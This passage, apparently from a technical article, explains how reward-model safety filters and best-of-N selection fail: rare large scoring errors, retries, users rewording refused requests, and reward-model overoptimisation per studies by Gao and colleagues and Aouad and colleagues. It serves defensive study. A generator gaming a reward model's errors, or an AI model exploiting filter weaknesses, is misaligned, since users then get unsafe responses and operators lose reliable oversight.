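| 2 points | 86% | 21% | 25% |

The model still ranks most pairs correctly after the spread doubles, but false alarms quadruple and misses nearly triple. If the averages also shift, one of the two rates could be much worse.

There is less evidence on unfamiliar topics and long conversations. Puri and Prakash's experiment with medical answers suggests that training on one subject can make a reward model worse on others. Long conversations are a concern because many preference pairs are short. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained with a limit of 16,000 tokens, but a model trained with a 2,048-token limit has not been trained to score longer conversations.

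A reward model's worst results for any language or topic are more informative than its average. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained nine versions of a generator, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 human votes comparing them. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted these votes better than its average accuracy, with a correlation as high as 0.80. The researchers studied training rather than filtering, and they had removed harmful conversations from their preference data. The finding probably applies to filters too, because a filter that works in English but fails in Korean gives Korean speakers little protection.

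An operator can monitor the share of responses that a running filter blocks. The filter in the earlier example blocked 585 of 10,000 responses, and chance alone would usually change that count by no more than about 47. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 6%, the filter would block 99 more responses, which would stand out. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 50%, it would block only 40 fewer, which would look like ordinary variation. The block rate can therefore reveal new false alarms, but finding new misses requires people to label fresh responses.

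People who try to get around a filter also change its inputs. An average miss rate then means little, because once they find a weakness they can keep using it. Operators can keep some test prompts private, investigate repeated attempts and add confirmed misses to the training data.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model's own scores to steer a language model towards responses that the reward model gets wrong. Adding enough of these examples to make up about 5% of the training data made the reward model more robust to changed inputs, with little loss of ordinary performance. The paper doesn't claim that this protects against every kind of rewording.

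### Why the highest score is often a mistake

Each extra response in best-of-N is another chance for the reward model to score a bad one too highly, and this risk can outweigh the benefit of having more responses to choose from.

Suppose that half of the responses to a prompt are unsafe. The reward model normally scores every safe response above every unsafe one, but 1 in 100 unsafe responses gets a higher score than any safe response. The chance that best-of-N picks an unsafe response is then

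$$1-0.995^N+0.495^N$$

The first two terms give the chance that at least one response has this large error. The last term gives the chance that all the responses are unsafe and none has such an error.

| Responses | Chance of showing an unsafe one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 8.0% |
| 8 | 4.3% |
| 16 | 7.7% |
| 64 | 27% |

The first few added responses help because they make it likely that at least one is safe. After about 7, adding more makes the result worse. With a perfect reward model, the result would improve with every added response, so rare, large errors matter more here than average accuracy.

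Retries have a similar effect on a threshold filter. If a prompt's responses are unsafe 95% of the time, and the filter has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the user sees an unsafe response 9.5% of the time with one attempt. If the generator may try up to four times, this rises to 31%, because each attempt is another chance for the filter to miss an unsafe response. A user who keeps rewording a refused request creates the same risk.

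### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means selecting or training so hard for a reward model's score that the responses get worse. Measuring it with people is expensive because they would have to judge responses at every level of selection. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them, and then selected responses with the proxies. They used the gold model's scores to check whether the selected responses had improved.

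To compare levels of selection, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected responses differ from what the generator normally writes. For best-of-N, it has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses. For winners, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so

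$$\text{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The divergence is 0.64 for $N=4$ and 1.84 for $N=16$. It doesn't depend on the reward model's quality, so a model that gave random scores would produce the same values.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed this curve, where $d$ is the square root of the divergence:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The gold score rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. This formula was chosen using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The last column of the table uses made-up values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, to show the shape of the curve.

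| $N$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values, average quality peaks at about 1,400 responses, and 16 responses provide 79% of the maximum gain. But a safety filter can start to let through more unsafe responses long before average quality falls, as in the example with rare, large errors.

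Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. More training pairs also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of pairs improved the results substantially, but training four times on the same pairs made no difference. The generator's size hardly affected where the gold score peaked.

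### What later studies changed

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of more preference pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models: a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and proxies built on Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of pairs, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and selected from up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold score that each proxy reached closely followed

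$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

Under this formula, more pairs always help, but each tenfold increase helps slightly less than the one before. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs helps about 12% less than going from 1,000 to 10,000. The formula still fitted well when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels, a higher error rate than BeaverTails implies for human harmlessness comparisons.

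The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more pairs from the effect of more prompts, because every prompt had 300 pairs. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A developer collecting safety pairs should therefore not assume that extra pairs for the same prompts would help as much.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model, the possible gain depends on the smaller of the divergence and the logarithm of the number of preference pairs. A team with more pairs can select from more responses before errors stop average quality from rising. For a filter that selects from 4 or 16 responses, the divergence is usually smaller, so average quality should still be rising.

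Tests on real tasks partly support this. Frick and colleagues had reward models pick from up to 32 responses to questions with checkable answers. On a programming test, many of the models picked worse responses as the number of responses grew. When Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI ran the V2 models on the same set of tasks, every model's picks kept improving up to 32 responses, except those of the 1.7-billion-parameter model on a set of difficult science questions. None of these tasks measured safety.

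Selection can also make style biases worse in small models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that gold performance also rose and then fell with DPO and similar methods, and that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known cue is not enough.

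### Reducing selection errors

The simplest way to be conservative is to sample fewer responses, which means using a small N. Gao and colleagues found that, in reinforcement learning, penalizing divergence gave no better gold score at a given divergence than stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The best-of-N equivalent of stopping early is to limit N to perhaps 4 or 8, combined with a threshold so that the system can still refuse. Rho and Lee's method also limits selection by stopping once a response scores above a calibrated threshold.

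An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. A cautious version uses the lowest score, so a bad response passes only if every model scores it too high. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or deliberately pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation, but *Helping or Herding?* concluded that ensembles don't eliminate it. The benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. In the example with 16 responses, adding a second model with independent errors would cut the chance of showing an unsafe response from 7.7% to below 0.1%. If the models shared half of their large errors, the chance would still be 3.9%. Using two models also doubles the computation needed for scoring, and taking the lower score at the same threshold increases false alarms.

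New labels are the only remedy that corrects the reward model's mistakes instead of limiting their effect. The most useful responses to label are those that win best-of-N selection, because the reward model makes large errors on them far more often than on a random sample. Even a few thousand would be a modest addition to a typical training set.

Developers can use the same labels to check whether N is too high. They can generate 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, find the winner among the first 4, the first 8 and all 16, and have people label the winners without seeing their scores. The reward model's scores can't replace these labels, because the winner's score never falls as N increases. If the share of unsafe winners rose from 4.3% with 8 responses to 7.7% with 16, as in the example, 500 prompts would probably be enough to detect the increase.
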